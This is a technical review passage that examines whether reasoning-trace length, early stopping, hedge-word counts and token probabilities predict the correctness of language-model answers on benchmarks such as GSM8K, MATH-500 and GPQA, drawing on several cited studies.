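The 100% accuracy on MATH-500 at 1,024 tokens comes from a single finished trace. The first figure on that benchmark based on a sizable sample is at 2,048 tokens, where 70 of 89 finished answers were right, so a user who trusted those stops would be wrong about one time in five. At the same budget, thinking mode correctly answered 81.4% of the problems in the benchmark's easiest category, counting runs that didn't finish. Knowing that a problem was in that category would therefore have been about as good a sign of a correct answer as seeing the model stop.

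The truncated runs on MATH-500 aren't directly comparable with those on GSM8K. The MATH-500 outputs average 544 tokens under a 512-token cap. The extra 32 tokens match a short additional pass that some of the study's scripts use to make the model answer after the budget runs out. Those runs are forced exits, so their accuracy partly reflects how well the model can answer from incomplete reasoning.

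In the baseline runs of *SwiReasoning* (2025), a paper about a different way of controlling how models reason, the same model got 96.4% of MATH-500 right across all runs, also with greedy decoding but with an ample token budget. This makes the 78.7% for early finishers look even stranger. I suspect grading explains part of the gap, because many MATH-500 answers are fractions or algebraic expressions, and a rule that falls back on the last number can mark a right answer wrong.

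Jiang and colleagues give an example of how a larger budget allows runs with wrong answers to finish. They ran a compressed version of Qwen3-8B several times on one hard question, the least odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$, and selected three runs to illustrate the possible outcomes. One run gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another miscalculated a remainder, rejected 97, and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing primes when it reached the cap of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, only the first run would count as a natural stop. With 4,000 tokens, the second would also count.

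The weakest evidence for the claim comes from a different model family. Nie and colleagues write that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, shows similar natural-stop behaviour. They don't give the accuracy of its natural stops, but their totals set a ceiling. On GSM8K at 1,024 tokens, the model got 63.8% right, and 1.4% of the runs needed a forced answer because they hadn't finished. Even if every right answer came from a finished run, the PPV would be at most

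$$\frac{0.638}{1 - 0.014} = 64.7\%$$

If all the forced answers were right, the positive predictive value (PPV) would be 63.3%. Almost every run finished, so the PPV has to be close to the base rate, and its narrow range isn't surprising. The low PPV contradicts the claim, because more than a third of the answers that finished were wrong. These runs averaged 378 tokens, so most stopped well before the cap.

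The same calculation gives a ceiling of 68.5% at 512 tokens and 63.1% on MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens. Answers that finish within a much stricter token limit might still be reliable. Only about 15% of the GSM8K runs finished within 256 tokens, and the totals are consistent with all of those answers being right.

In *SwiReasoning*, the same DeepSeek model with greedy decoding solved about 86% of GSM8K problems, with average lengths of roughly 1,300 to 2,400 tokens. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the model wrote less than a third as much and was about 22 points less accurate, so it stopped early on problems that it could often have solved with more reasoning. The prompt or the way the software formats the conversation could explain the difference.

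The set-up affects response length for Qwen3-8B too. In the *SwiReasoning* baselines, greedy runs capped at 512 tokens averaged 512 tokens and got 25.9% right. With an average that high, at most about 2% of them can have ended below 95% of the cap. In Nie and colleagues' runs, 37.4% did, with the same model, benchmark, budget and decoding rule. With ample room, the *SwiReasoning* runs averaged about 2,200 tokens, while those of Nie and colleagues averaged 744 at a cap of 2,048. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which put a requested length in the prompt, reports averages between 433 and 735 tokens. The 512-token threshold may therefore flag almost no answers in another system.

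The decoding method also affects how often a run stops early. On 200 GSM8K problems with a cap of 256 tokens, Nie and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 0.7, which sometimes picks less probable tokens. The share of thinking runs that stopped before the cap fell from 2% to zero.

### Non-thinking mode, from the counts

Qwen3 can also answer without a reasoning trace. In this non-thinking mode the model may still show some working in its answer, but it writes much less, averaging 146 tokens on GSM8K with a budget of 256. Nie and colleagues found that it beats thinking mode at small budgets, as *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* had found for budgets below about 3,000 tokens on most of its benchmarks. A natural stop here ends the answer rather than a stretch of reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about reasoning traces. It is useful because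 the paper gives exact counts:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before 256 tokens | 1,106 | 65 | 1,171 | 94.4% |
| Reached 256 tokens | 48 | 100 | 148 | 32.4% |
| All | 1,154 | 165 | 1,319 | 87.5% |

An early stop flags 1,106 of the 1,154 right answers, a sensitivity of 95.8%. It also flags 65 of the 165 wrong answers, or 39.4%. As a two-valued score, it has an AUROC of 0.78, though many of the 100 wrong answers in the second row may be wrong only because the cap cut them off.

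The PPV of 94.4% owes a lot to the base rate. If the model were right on a share $\pi$ of the questions, and the stop still flagged 95.8% of right answers and 39.4% of wrong ones, the PPV would be

$$\text{PPV}(\pi) = \frac{0.958\,\pi}{0.958\,\pi + 0.394\,(1-\pi)}$$

At a base rate of $\pi = 0.875$, this gives the observed 94.4%. At 50% it gives about 71%, and at 20% it gives 38%. Someone who saw only the 94.4% might expect similar accuracy on much harder questions, where the signal would be far less reliable.

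The formula assumes that the two flagging rates stay the same on harder questions, but on MATH-500 they don't. In a pilot with 200 problems and a budget of 512 tokens, non-thinking mode got 47.5% right, so the formula predicts a PPV of 69%. Of the 94 runs that stopped, 87 or 90 were right, depending on the type of GPU, which gives an actual PPV of 93% or 96%.

The formula fails here because the low base rate came largely from truncation. More than half the runs hit the cap, so most of the wrong answers never had a chance to stop. (A separate failure analysis in the paper lists ten accepted wrong answers among the first 100 MATH-500 problems, which is hard to square with four to seven among 200. The true figure may be lower than 93%.)

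As the budget grows, wrong answers also get to finish. The full MATH-500 set gives ceilings for non-thinking mode, calculated in the same way as for DeepSeek:

| Budget | Runs that stopped | Right overall | Highest possible PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 42.8% | 40.6% | 94.9% |
| 1,024 | 76.2% | 59.8% | 78.5% |
| 2,048 | 87.8% | 64.4% | 73.3% |

The base rate rises down the table while the ceiling falls. At 2,048 tokens the formula predicts 81%, which is too high this time. The GSM8K rates therefore don't transfer in either direction, so anyone who wants to use the signal on new questions has to measure the rates again.

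On GSM8K, doubling the budget to 512 tokens makes finishing within it nearly useless as a signal of confidence in non-thinking mode. At that budget, 99.7% of runs finish, so their accuracy (the PPV) can be at most 93.4%, compared with a base rate of 93.1% for all runs.

### Using the stop to route questions

Nie and colleagues decide which questions get more computation by checking whether the model finishes its non-thinking answer within a token budget. In the simplest version, a two-stage cascade they call Town, the model first answers without thinking, with a budget of 256 tokens. If it finishes in time, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, the model tries the question again in thinking mode with a second budget. On GSM8K, the 148 problems in the second row of the two-by-two table go to this second stage.

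A recovery is a problem that non-thinking mode got wrong and thinking mode gets right. A regret is the reverse. One analysis in the paper varies the second budget:

| Thinking budget | Recoveries | Regrets | Net | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 22 | 37 | −15 | 86.4% | 204 |
| 1,024 | 53 | 11 | +42 | 90.7% | 248 |
| 2,048 | 78 | 1 | +77 | 93.3% | 287 |

The cascade uses the same signal in every row, so it passes on the same problems. With 512 thinking tokens, it scores below the 87.5% that non-thinking mode gets alone, because many of the thinking runs don't finish. With 2,048 tokens, it does much better.

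However, raising the non-thinking budget from 256 to 512 tokens gives 93.1% accuracy at an average of 152 tokens, nearly matching the best cascade with about half the tokens. On this benchmark, runs that failed to stop within the budget usually needed a little more room to finish the answer rather than a different way of reasoning.

The stop carries some information about which questions to send on. Nie and colleagues compared routing on the stop with routing the same number of problems at random, using the same thinking runs for both. Routing on the stop produced 64 recoveries and 19 regrets, a net gain of 45, while random routing produced about 13 recoveries and 46 regrets, a net loss of 33. They also note that the stop-based router is equivalent to one that uses token length, which follows from the cap being fixed.

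That net gain conflicts with the paper's main results table. Both describe a cascade with 256 tokens for the first stage and 512 for thinking, but the accuracy reported with the net gain is 90.9%, while the table lists 85.97%. The first stage contributes 1,106 right answers in both cases. At 90.9% accuracy, the total is 1,199, so thinking mode must have solved 93 of the 148 remaining problems. At 85.97%, the total is 1,134, so it solved only 28. Non-thinking mode had already solved 48 of the 148, so the cascade either gained 45 right answers or lost 20.

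The likely cause is a difference in the thinking runs. The 90.9% comes from the analysis in which thinking mode scored 65.2% on the full benchmark, not 56.9%, and the paper notes that some experiments added the short pass that makes the model answer. The loss seems a better guide to results without that pass, since the table of budgets also shows a loss at 512 tokens.

High accuracy among answers that stop early doesn't guarantee that a cascade will be more accurate overall. In a test of Qwen3.5-27B on 200 GSM8K problems, 120 non-thinking runs stopped within 256 tokens, and 117 of those answers were right. The other 80 problems went to an extended version of the cascade with 512 tokens for thinking, which solved only three of them. Overall accuracy was 60.0% with routing, compared with 67.5% without it.

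## Trace length and correctness when the budget is ample

When Nie and colleagues capped runs at 512 tokens, most runs that didn't stop early had not finished. With a budget of tens of thousands of tokens, nearly every run finishes, so we can compare the lengths of traces that led to right and wrong answers. Length then works as a graded score of confidence, where a shorter trace suggests more confidence.

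### How well length ranks answers

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this score in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, which later appeared at an ICML 2026 workshop. They tested eight models on ten sets of 1,000 questions, mostly about general knowledge, science and medicine, and each model answered each question once. Two are ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The other six are reasoning models that developers built by training Qwen2.5 on traces from DeepSeek-R1. One of the six, Skywork-OR1, then went through reinforcement learning as well.

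These are AUROCs, averaged over the ten question sets and three prompts:

| Model | Trace length | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| iw-SFT-32B | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (ordinary) | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.622 |
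| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.622 | 0.607 | 0.649 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.695 |

Length reaches 0.62 to 0.75 for the reasoning models and 0.57 to 0.60 for the ordinary ones.

The main runs had a cap of 4,096 tokens, which isn't ample for models like these. A run that hits the cap has the greatest possible length and usually no answer, so it raises the AUROC, just as truncation widened the gap on GSM8K. Another experiment in the paper used a cap of 8,192, which allows a rough check of this effect. With the same plain prompt, the average AUROC for OpenThinker2 was 0.735 at the lower cap and 0.728 at the higher one, and for Skywork-OR1 it was 0.720 and 0.693. The second experiment also sampled at temperature 1 rather than 0, so the cap isn't the only difference, but truncation doesn't seem to create most of the signal.

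*U-Space* gives a cleaner figure. It allowed 65,536 tokens for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 and 32,768 for Magistral 1.1, and left out any run that didn't finish. Across four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and olympiad maths, trace length had an AUROC of 0.701, 0.677 and 0.678 for the three models, or 0.686 on average. These models come from three different developers, whereas all the reasoning models in the table learned from the same teacher.

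An AUROC of 0.686 is a modest signal. In the *U-Space* tests, 74.5% of answers were right on average. If the lengths of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width on some scale, the shortest half would be right about 85% of the time and the shortest tenth about 92%. A user who accepted only the shortest tenth would still get about eight wrong answers in every hundred, compared with one in a hundred for the early stops on GSM8K.

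### Length and stated confidence

Someone who can't see token probabilities could also ask the model how sure it is. Devic and colleagues asked for confidence in three forms: a phrase such as "highly likely", a number from 0 to 100, and a list of up to five guesses with a confidence for each. Averaged over the three, stated confidence ranks answers about as well as trace length does.

Stated confidence is more sensitive than trace length to the wording of the prompt. For Skywork-OR1, the average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.676 when expressed in phrases and 0.760 when expressed in numbers, while that of length stayed between 0.709 and 0.721 across all three prompts. Length also predicts correctness when the prompt requests only an answer. For each of three 32-billion-parameter models, its average AUROC with that prompt was within 0.005 of its average with the numeric prompt.

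Trace length and stated confidence overlap only partly as signals. Devic and colleagues rescaled each to have mean zero and unit variance and added them, a method that doesn't need correct answers to learn from. For the four larger reasoning models, the sum beat both signals in about 90% of the 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set. One reason may be that stated confidence is coarse. Skywork-OR1 gave only multiples of five, very often 85 or 95, and length can separate answers with the same score.

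In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tracked trace length and stated confidence on science questions, with a limit of 32,000 new tokens. Accuracy fell as traces got longer, and so did stated confidence, most sharply for DeepSeek-R1. For traces shorter than 10,000 tokens, the calibration error stayed roughly level, which suggests that stated confidence fell about as fast as accuracy. If so, stated confidence already gives a user part of the information in trace length.

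Some models were poorly calibrated. R1-Distill-32B answered 48.1% of the graduate-level questions in SuperGPQA correctly and had a calibration error of 0.352. The smaller models' calibration error rose modestly beyond 10,000 tokens, so an answer that follows a very long trace may deserve less confidence than the model expresses.

### Harder questions or worse attempts

Differences in difficulty between questions can make longer traces less accurate, but so can attempts at a single question that go badly and drag on. Let $L$ be the trace length, $Q$ the question, and $C$ equal 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The covariance between length and correctness then splits exactly:

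$$\text{Cov}(L,C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Cov}(L,C \mid Q)\bigr] + \text{Cov}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L \mid Q],\,\mathbb{E}[C \mid Q]\bigr)$$

The last term comes from differences between questions, and the one before it comes from differences between repeated attempts at the same question. If difficulty explained everything, the term for repeated attempts would be zero, as with the idealised solver that faced a mixture of strong and weak evidence.

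The AUROCs in the table can't separate the two terms, because each model answered each question only once. To test for difficulty, Devic and colleagues ran OpenThinker2 on 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, a maths collection with difficulty ratings produced by a language model. Correct answers got longer as the rating rose, but length still predicted correctness better than chance within every difficulty level.

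This weakens the difficulty account but doesn't rule it out. Two problems with the same rating can be very different in difficulty for a given model, and Devic and colleagues acknowledge that another measure of difficulty might track length more closely.

Repeated attempts at the same question avoid this problem. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, had two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer 150 maths problems from five benchmarks ten times each. They dropped problems where all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, then compared the average lengths of right and wrong answers to each remaining problem. Wrong answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter model. These gaps are large, given that the larger model averages 7,414 tokens on the AMC problems and 11,382 on the harder AIME problems.

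The question is the same on both sides of each comparison, so its difficulty can't explain the gap. However, a gap between averages shows poorly how well length separates right answers from wrong ones. Devic and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B with slightly different methods and tested both on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Training method | Mean length, right | Mean length, wrong | Median, right | Median, wrong | AUROC of length |
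|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 795 | 2,846 | 631 | 836 | 0.643 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1,003 | 1,314 | 921 | 1,093 | 0.683 |

Lengths are in characters. Wrong answers average 3.6 times the length of right ones in the first row and only 1.3 times in the second, yet length ranks answers better in the second row. A few very long wrong answers can raise the mean even when most wrong answers are about as long as right ones.

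Something similar could explain the gaps of more than 5,000 tokens. Yi and colleagues give no token limit for that test, but their main evaluation used 16,000, and they print an example in which the smaller model, with that budget, breaks down into long strings of "Wait". Suppose that right answers average 5,000 tokens, that half the wrong answers also stop at 5,000, and that the other half run to the 16,000 limit. The gap would be 5,500 tokens, even though length would not help to judge the answers that had finished. The measurement shows that the course of an attempt matters as well as the question, but not how much of that effect would remain without the runs that never ended properly.

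Another example from the same paper suggests how an error can lengthen a trace. Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and each earns a fixed amount per dog. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on $4x$ more dogs or if $x$ of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. The model must find the nonzero value of $x$. The answer is 5, which makes the ratios 36 to 12 and 21 to 7, both equal to 3 to 1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model misread the set-up and repeatedly got $x = 0$. Because the problem rules that out, the model tried one new reading after another, which made the trace longer.

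The mistake lengthened the trace because it contradicted something in the question. A slip such as 74 for $7 \times 12$ in the pens problem contradicts nothing in the question, so the model can finish as quickly as it would with the right answer. If this is typical, short traces should contain few errors that lead to a contradiction later, but they could contain any number of errors like the one in the pens problem.

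### Forking tokens and training

Devic and colleagues trace much of the signal to what they call forking tokens, such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait". These tend to appear where the model's next-token distribution has high entropy, so the text could easily have gone another way. For each question set, the researchers took the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy, among those that occurred in at least 20 responses, and counted them in every trace.

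The count predicts errors about as well as length. For OpenThinker2, its average AUROC was 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. For Skywork-OR1, the figures were 0.699 and 0.693, and for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, both were below 0.60. Counting a single word, usually "maybe", gave 0.724 for OpenThinker2, but that figure is too favorable because the researchers picked the best of the 50 words for each question set after seeing which answers were right. A fixed list of six markers ("maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or") is a fairer test, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of length's for all four larger reasoning models.

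This fits the story of the dogs, in which each "maybe" opens another line of reasoning and makes the trace longer. But a long trace contains more of almost every word, so length and the number of forking tokens are bound to correlate somewhat. Combining the count with length improved on the count alone by only 0.001 for OpenThinker2 and 0.003 for Skywork-OR1, so the two carry nearly the same information. Counting how often "maybe" occurs per thousand tokens would better test whether hesitation matters apart from length.

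The signal could also be a by-product of training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, divides the reward signal for each answer by the answer's length, which reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO omits this division. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B in the table of TriviaQA lengths came from a test of this explanation. Across all ten question sets, the AUROC of length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with Dr. GRPO.

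The division therefore isn't necessary for the signal. However, both gains are only about 0.03, and Nemotron-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, reaches 0.669. We can learn little from the experiment about where the larger part of that model's signal comes from. Skywork-OR1 was also trained without the division, and its wrong answers on TriviaQA are still much longer than its right ones. But as Devic and colleagues point out, it could have inherited this pattern from DeepSeek-R1.

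### Where the signal weakens or reverses

Length predicts correctness less well on question sets where the model is less accurate. Across their ten question sets, Devic and colleagues found correlations between accuracy and the AUROC of length of 0.63, 0.66 and 0.74 for three of the larger reasoning models. With the numeric prompt, the four larger models answered 39% to 46% of the SuperGPQA questions correctly, and length had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.60. On MMLU, an easier multiple-choice test, they answered about 90% correctly, and the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.82.

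Accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because some question sets break the pattern. On NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions, the models were right only 51% to 54% of the time, but length reached 0.67 to 0.74. On Folktexts, which asks whether a person's income is above a threshold given a few census details, they were right 71% to 75% of the time, but length reached only 0.56 to 0.69. Two people with the same details can have different incomes, so many errors on Folktexts come from chance rather than flawed reasoning, and there is no reason for them to lengthen the trace.

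In a few cases the relationship reverses. For the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B on NonambigQA, length had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.44 with two of the three prompts, so longer answers were more often right. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 was also most accurate at moderate lengths rather than the shortest in the earlier MATH-500 results.

A short trace also seems an unreliable sign of success on tasks where models usually fail by leaving something out. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) gave models the text of a research paper and asked for a diagram of the causes and effects it describes. The papers' own diagrams have 37 links on average. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the ten models tested, scored 0.853 for the soundness of its links but only 0.305 for covering the links in the original diagram. In one case, DeepSeek-R1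 mentioned rainfall as a relevant factor in its trace but omitted it from the diagram.

On the pens problem, a model that has found 69 has nothing left to do. On the diagram task, a model can stop after ten sound links, with every reason to be confident in each, and still have missed most of the answer. Extra reasoning could help here even if it would be wasted on arithmetic. (It could also add unsupported links, so longer traces needn't score higher.)

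Yi and colleagues cite research by Cuadron and colleagues (2025) in which longer internal deliberation was associated with lower success rates on tasks that take a model many steps with tools. This agrees with the maths results, but these tasks may be different because a trace that covers many actions also gets longer when the task needs more of them.

### When the grader is sensitive to length

All these comparisons depend on a grader to decide which answers are right, and the grading rule can change how well a longer answer scores. In the diagram task, the main score credits any link that the text supports, even if it isn't in the original diagram. GPT 5.2 came second on that score but fell to fourth under a stricter rule that counts only links in the original, and the precision of its links dropped from 0.804 to 0.258. Saklad and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's strategy of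 favouring coverage, which the stricter rule rewards less.

A more awkward problem arises when the confidence score and the grader share a bias. *U-Space* cites Santilli and colleagues (2025), who showed that a shared sensitivity to length can distort the evaluation of confidence scores. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 40 of each are right. Length then carries no information, and its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose that the grader is perfect on short answers but overlooks the result in 10 of the 40 right long answers and marks them wrong:

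| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 40 | 10 |
| Long answers | 30 | 20 |

Of the answers marked right, 57.1% are short, compared with 33.3% of those marked wrong. The AUROC of length, treated as a score with two values, becomes

$$\frac{1 + 0.571 - 0.333}{2} = 0.62$$

This is as high as the average for OpenThinker3-7B, and it comes entirely from grading errors. A grader with the opposite bias, which marks long answers correct when in doubt, would hide a real signal. Errors unrelated to length would do less harm, since they only pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

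Devic and colleagues used a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as the grader, so their results could contain some of this bias. Their prompts reduce the risk by asking for a concise final answer in a fixed format. If the grader were still producing most of the signal, length should do much worse on multiple-choice questions, where the grader does little more than match an option, than on free-text ones. But with the prompt that asks for a confidence phrase, length reached 0.70 to 0.83 on MMLU, which is multiple choice, for the four larger reasoning models, not far below the 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, which is free text.

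## Trace length and token probabilities compared on the same outputs

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, by Asaad Althoubi, computes trace length, token-probability scores and several other signals for the same answers. It grades the answers by exact match on a number or option letter, which leaves little room for a bias toward short answers. An early stop is a cut-off on length, so comparing these signals indicates how much a user would lose by relying on the stop alone.

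### Eight models and five benchmarks

Althoubi ran eight models eight times on each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, giving 74,944 answers. Three of the benchmarks are maths with open-ended answers: MATH-500, 90 problems from AIME and 83 from AMC. The other two are multiple choice. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the MMLU-Pro sample has 300 questions with ten options each.

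Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each count as two of the eight models because each is run with thinking on and with thinking off. The weights are the same in both settings, so only the reasoning trace differs. The other four models are two reasoning models from the Olmo 3 family and two ordinary models from the Gemma 3 family.

On MATH-500, trace length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929, while the average entropy of the answer tokens, a logit-based score, reached only 0.389 to 0.618 on the same answers. Length scored at least 0.22 higher for every model, and entropy was worse than chance for four of the eight. Answer-token entropy is a weak baseline, since a finished trace usually leaves little uncertainty about the next few tokens. Its AUROC can also vary widely between benchmarks. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, it was 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME.

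The log-probability of the whole sequence behaved differently. Althoubi reports how much each signal's AUROC changed between MATH-500 and the other four benchmarks pooled, which also gives the level of length on those four:

| Model | Length, MATH-500 | Length, other four | Change in sequence log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.929 | 0.709 | +0.101 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.897 | 0.736 | 0.000 |
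| Gemma-3-12B | 0.893 | 0.713 | +0.076 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 0.868 | 0.739 | +0.141 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.865 | 0.754 | +0.146 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 0.857 | 0.778 | +0.027 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.854 | 0.727 | +0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 0.838 | 0.727 | −0.013 |

Length got worse for all eight models, while sequence log-probability improved for six. Althoubi calls length the least portable signal in the study, which is a fair warning against expecting 0.9 everywhere. But raw length has no fitted parameters that could fail to transfer, so the drop means that MATH-500 suits length unusually well. On the other benchmarks, length scores between 0.71 and 0.78, close to the 0.70 or so that other studies found with ample budgets. The last column lists only changes, so it doesn't show whether log-probability overtook length anywhere.

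Truncation explains little of the MATH-500 result. Qwen3-8B hit the 32,768-token limit in 0.55% of its thinking runs, and 4.3% of its answers were wrong. Even if every run that hit the limit counted as wrong, length would still have an AUROC of about 0.85 on the remaining runs. Truncation is a more serious problem on AIME, where Olmo-3-Think-32B hit the limit in 10.3% of runs and was wrong in 22.5%, so unfinished runs could make up nearly half of its errors.

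Devic and colleagues argued that reasoning training makes length informative, and the table also bears on this claim. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would work better for reasoning models, but the averages were nearly equal, at 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, ranked first. However, when the same weights were run with thinking on and off, length did better with thinking on, by 0.030 at 8B and 0.011 at 32B. These differences are small and come without error bars. They also measure the effect of using a reasoning trace, not of the training, which is the same in both modes.

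Turning on thinking mode in Qwen3-8B changed the sign of answer log-probability's weight in a combined score. In the 32B model, the weight was negative in both modes, −0.080 with thinking off and −0.379 with it on, and Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller model. Each weight comes from a single fit, so it is safest to check the signal's direction on the model in use.

### Multiple choice and the guessing ceiling

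Across models and benchmarks, trace length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Luck could explain part of the difference, because a model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes guess correctly, and nothing in its output can distinguish those guesses from wrong ones.

Althoubi turns this into an upper limit for any confidence signal. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is then $a = K + (1-K)c$, so

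$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

The first part of the ceiling covers correct answers that were not guesses, which a perfect signal would rank above every wrong answer. The second part covers correct guesses, which even a perfect signal could distinguish from wrong guesses no better than chance.

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond right, excluding responses that matched no option. With four options per question, that implies it could answer 18.1% of the questions without guessing. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer 181 without guessing and guess on the other 819, getting about 205 of those right. More than half of its right answers would therefore be luck, and no signal could score above 0.735. Agreement among the eight runs scored 0.605 for this model, which looks less bad against a maximum of 0.735 than against 1.

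The derivation assumes that the model does no worse than chance on questions it can't answer. Tempting wrong options could break this assumption, and a signal that identified the questions where the model picks them could then beat the ceiling. Evidence also suggests that the model doesn't guess independently each time. With thinking on, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same GPQA-Diamond question matched 77.1% of the time, compared with one third for random picks among three wrong options. This doesn't by itself refute the ceiling, since a model could choose an option arbitrarily, repeat it in every run, and still be right on a quarter of such questions. Agreement stayed below the ceiling in all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark.

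Guessing can't explain why length does badly on MMLU-Pro. With ten options and fairly high accuracy, guessing only lowers the ceilings there to between 0.980 and 0.992, while length never exceeded 0.798 on either multiple-choice benchmark. Althoubi's explanation is that length varies little on such questions but widely on competition maths, where it tracks difficulty. The multiple-choice traces aren't short, though. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B averaged 9,458 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 5,251 on MATH-500.

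The study also can't separate the effect of answer format from that of subject, because all its open-ended questions are maths and neither multiple-choice set is a maths test. Devic and colleagues found that length worked only slightly better on free-text trivia than on multiple-choice MMLU, which suggests that the subject, or the spread of difficulty within it, matters more than the answer format.

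Exact matching doesn't remove every effect of length on grading, either. Gemma-3-12B gave a computed value instead of an option letter in 7.0% of its GPQA-Diamond responses. The grader marked these as wrong, and they tended to be long, which makes length look like a better confidence signal on multiple choice than it is.

### Hedge words after removing length

Counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" predict errors about as well as trace length does. Althoubi tested in two ways whether these counts improve predictions beyond length alone for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500.

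The first method was to rank the traces by length and by number of hedging expressions, predict the hedge ranking from the length ranking, and keep only the part that length didn't predict. The AUROC of the hedge count fell from 0.807 to 0.474, slightly below chance. The second method was to divide the number of hedging expressions by the length of the trace. This gave an AUROC of 0.611, compared with 0.815 for the raw count in the same analysis.

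Althoubi concludes that hedge counts are length in disguise. That seems mostly right for the counts, but 0.611 is still better than chance, so the rate of hedging may carry some information. (Or longer traces may simply hedge more per token, in which case the rate is partly a measure of length too.)

Removing the effect of length can also create strange results. For Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the hedge count's AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148. This drop more likely comes from tied hedge counts than from hedging being an excellent sign of a right answer among traces of similar length. An ordinary model rarely hedges, so most traces tie at or near zero. Subtracting a prediction based on length then ranks the tied traces by length, but in the wrong direction. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, and reversing it would give 0.107, which is close to 0.148.

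### Using the signals to choose an answer

A signal can rank answers well without changing any decision. Confidence is often used to improve majority voting, in which a system runs the model several times and returns the most frequent answer. Althoubi weighted each vote using one of six signals, including length, log-probability and token entropy, and also tried a learned combination of all six. Testing these methods on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with a plain majority vote.

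None of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons. Five had a p-value below 0.05 before correction, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The average gain from weighting was about 0.6 percentage points on AIME and 0.15 on MATH-500.

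Weighting votes by confidence has little effect when there are only eight votes. If five runs produce 69 and three produce 84, then 84 wins only if its runs have an average weight more than 5/3 times that of the other five. Most confidence scores don't vary that much between attempts at the same question, and on many questions all the runs agree.

The tests cover weighting but not filtering, which discards most runs before the vote. They also use only eight runs per question, while DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues built on their lowest-window score, filters hundreds.

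### A confidence score that mostly measures length

In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Pragna Mallappa tested DeepConf's lowest-window score on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model produced 16 traces of up to 8,192 tokens for each of 200 MATH-500 and 300 GSM8K problems. The AUROCs compare right and wrong answers to the same problem and exclude traces that never reached an answer, so differences in problem difficulty and truncated traces can't explain the result.

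| Score | MATH-500 | MATH-500, length removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.715 | | 0.636 | |
| Lowest 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.486 | 0.625 | 0.520 |
| Learned fluctuation score | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.644 | 0.601 |

Trace length did better than the confidence score on MATH-500 and about as well on GSM8K. With the effect of length removed, the confidence score did no better than chance.

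This is partly because the score is the lowest window average, and a longer trace has more windows. Suppose the average confidence in each window is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the curve is the same for right and wrong traces. The expected minimum equals the mean for a trace with one window, but is $0.85s$ lower with three windows and $1.54s$ lower with ten. Longer traces therefore tend to get worse scores even when the model is no less confident on average.

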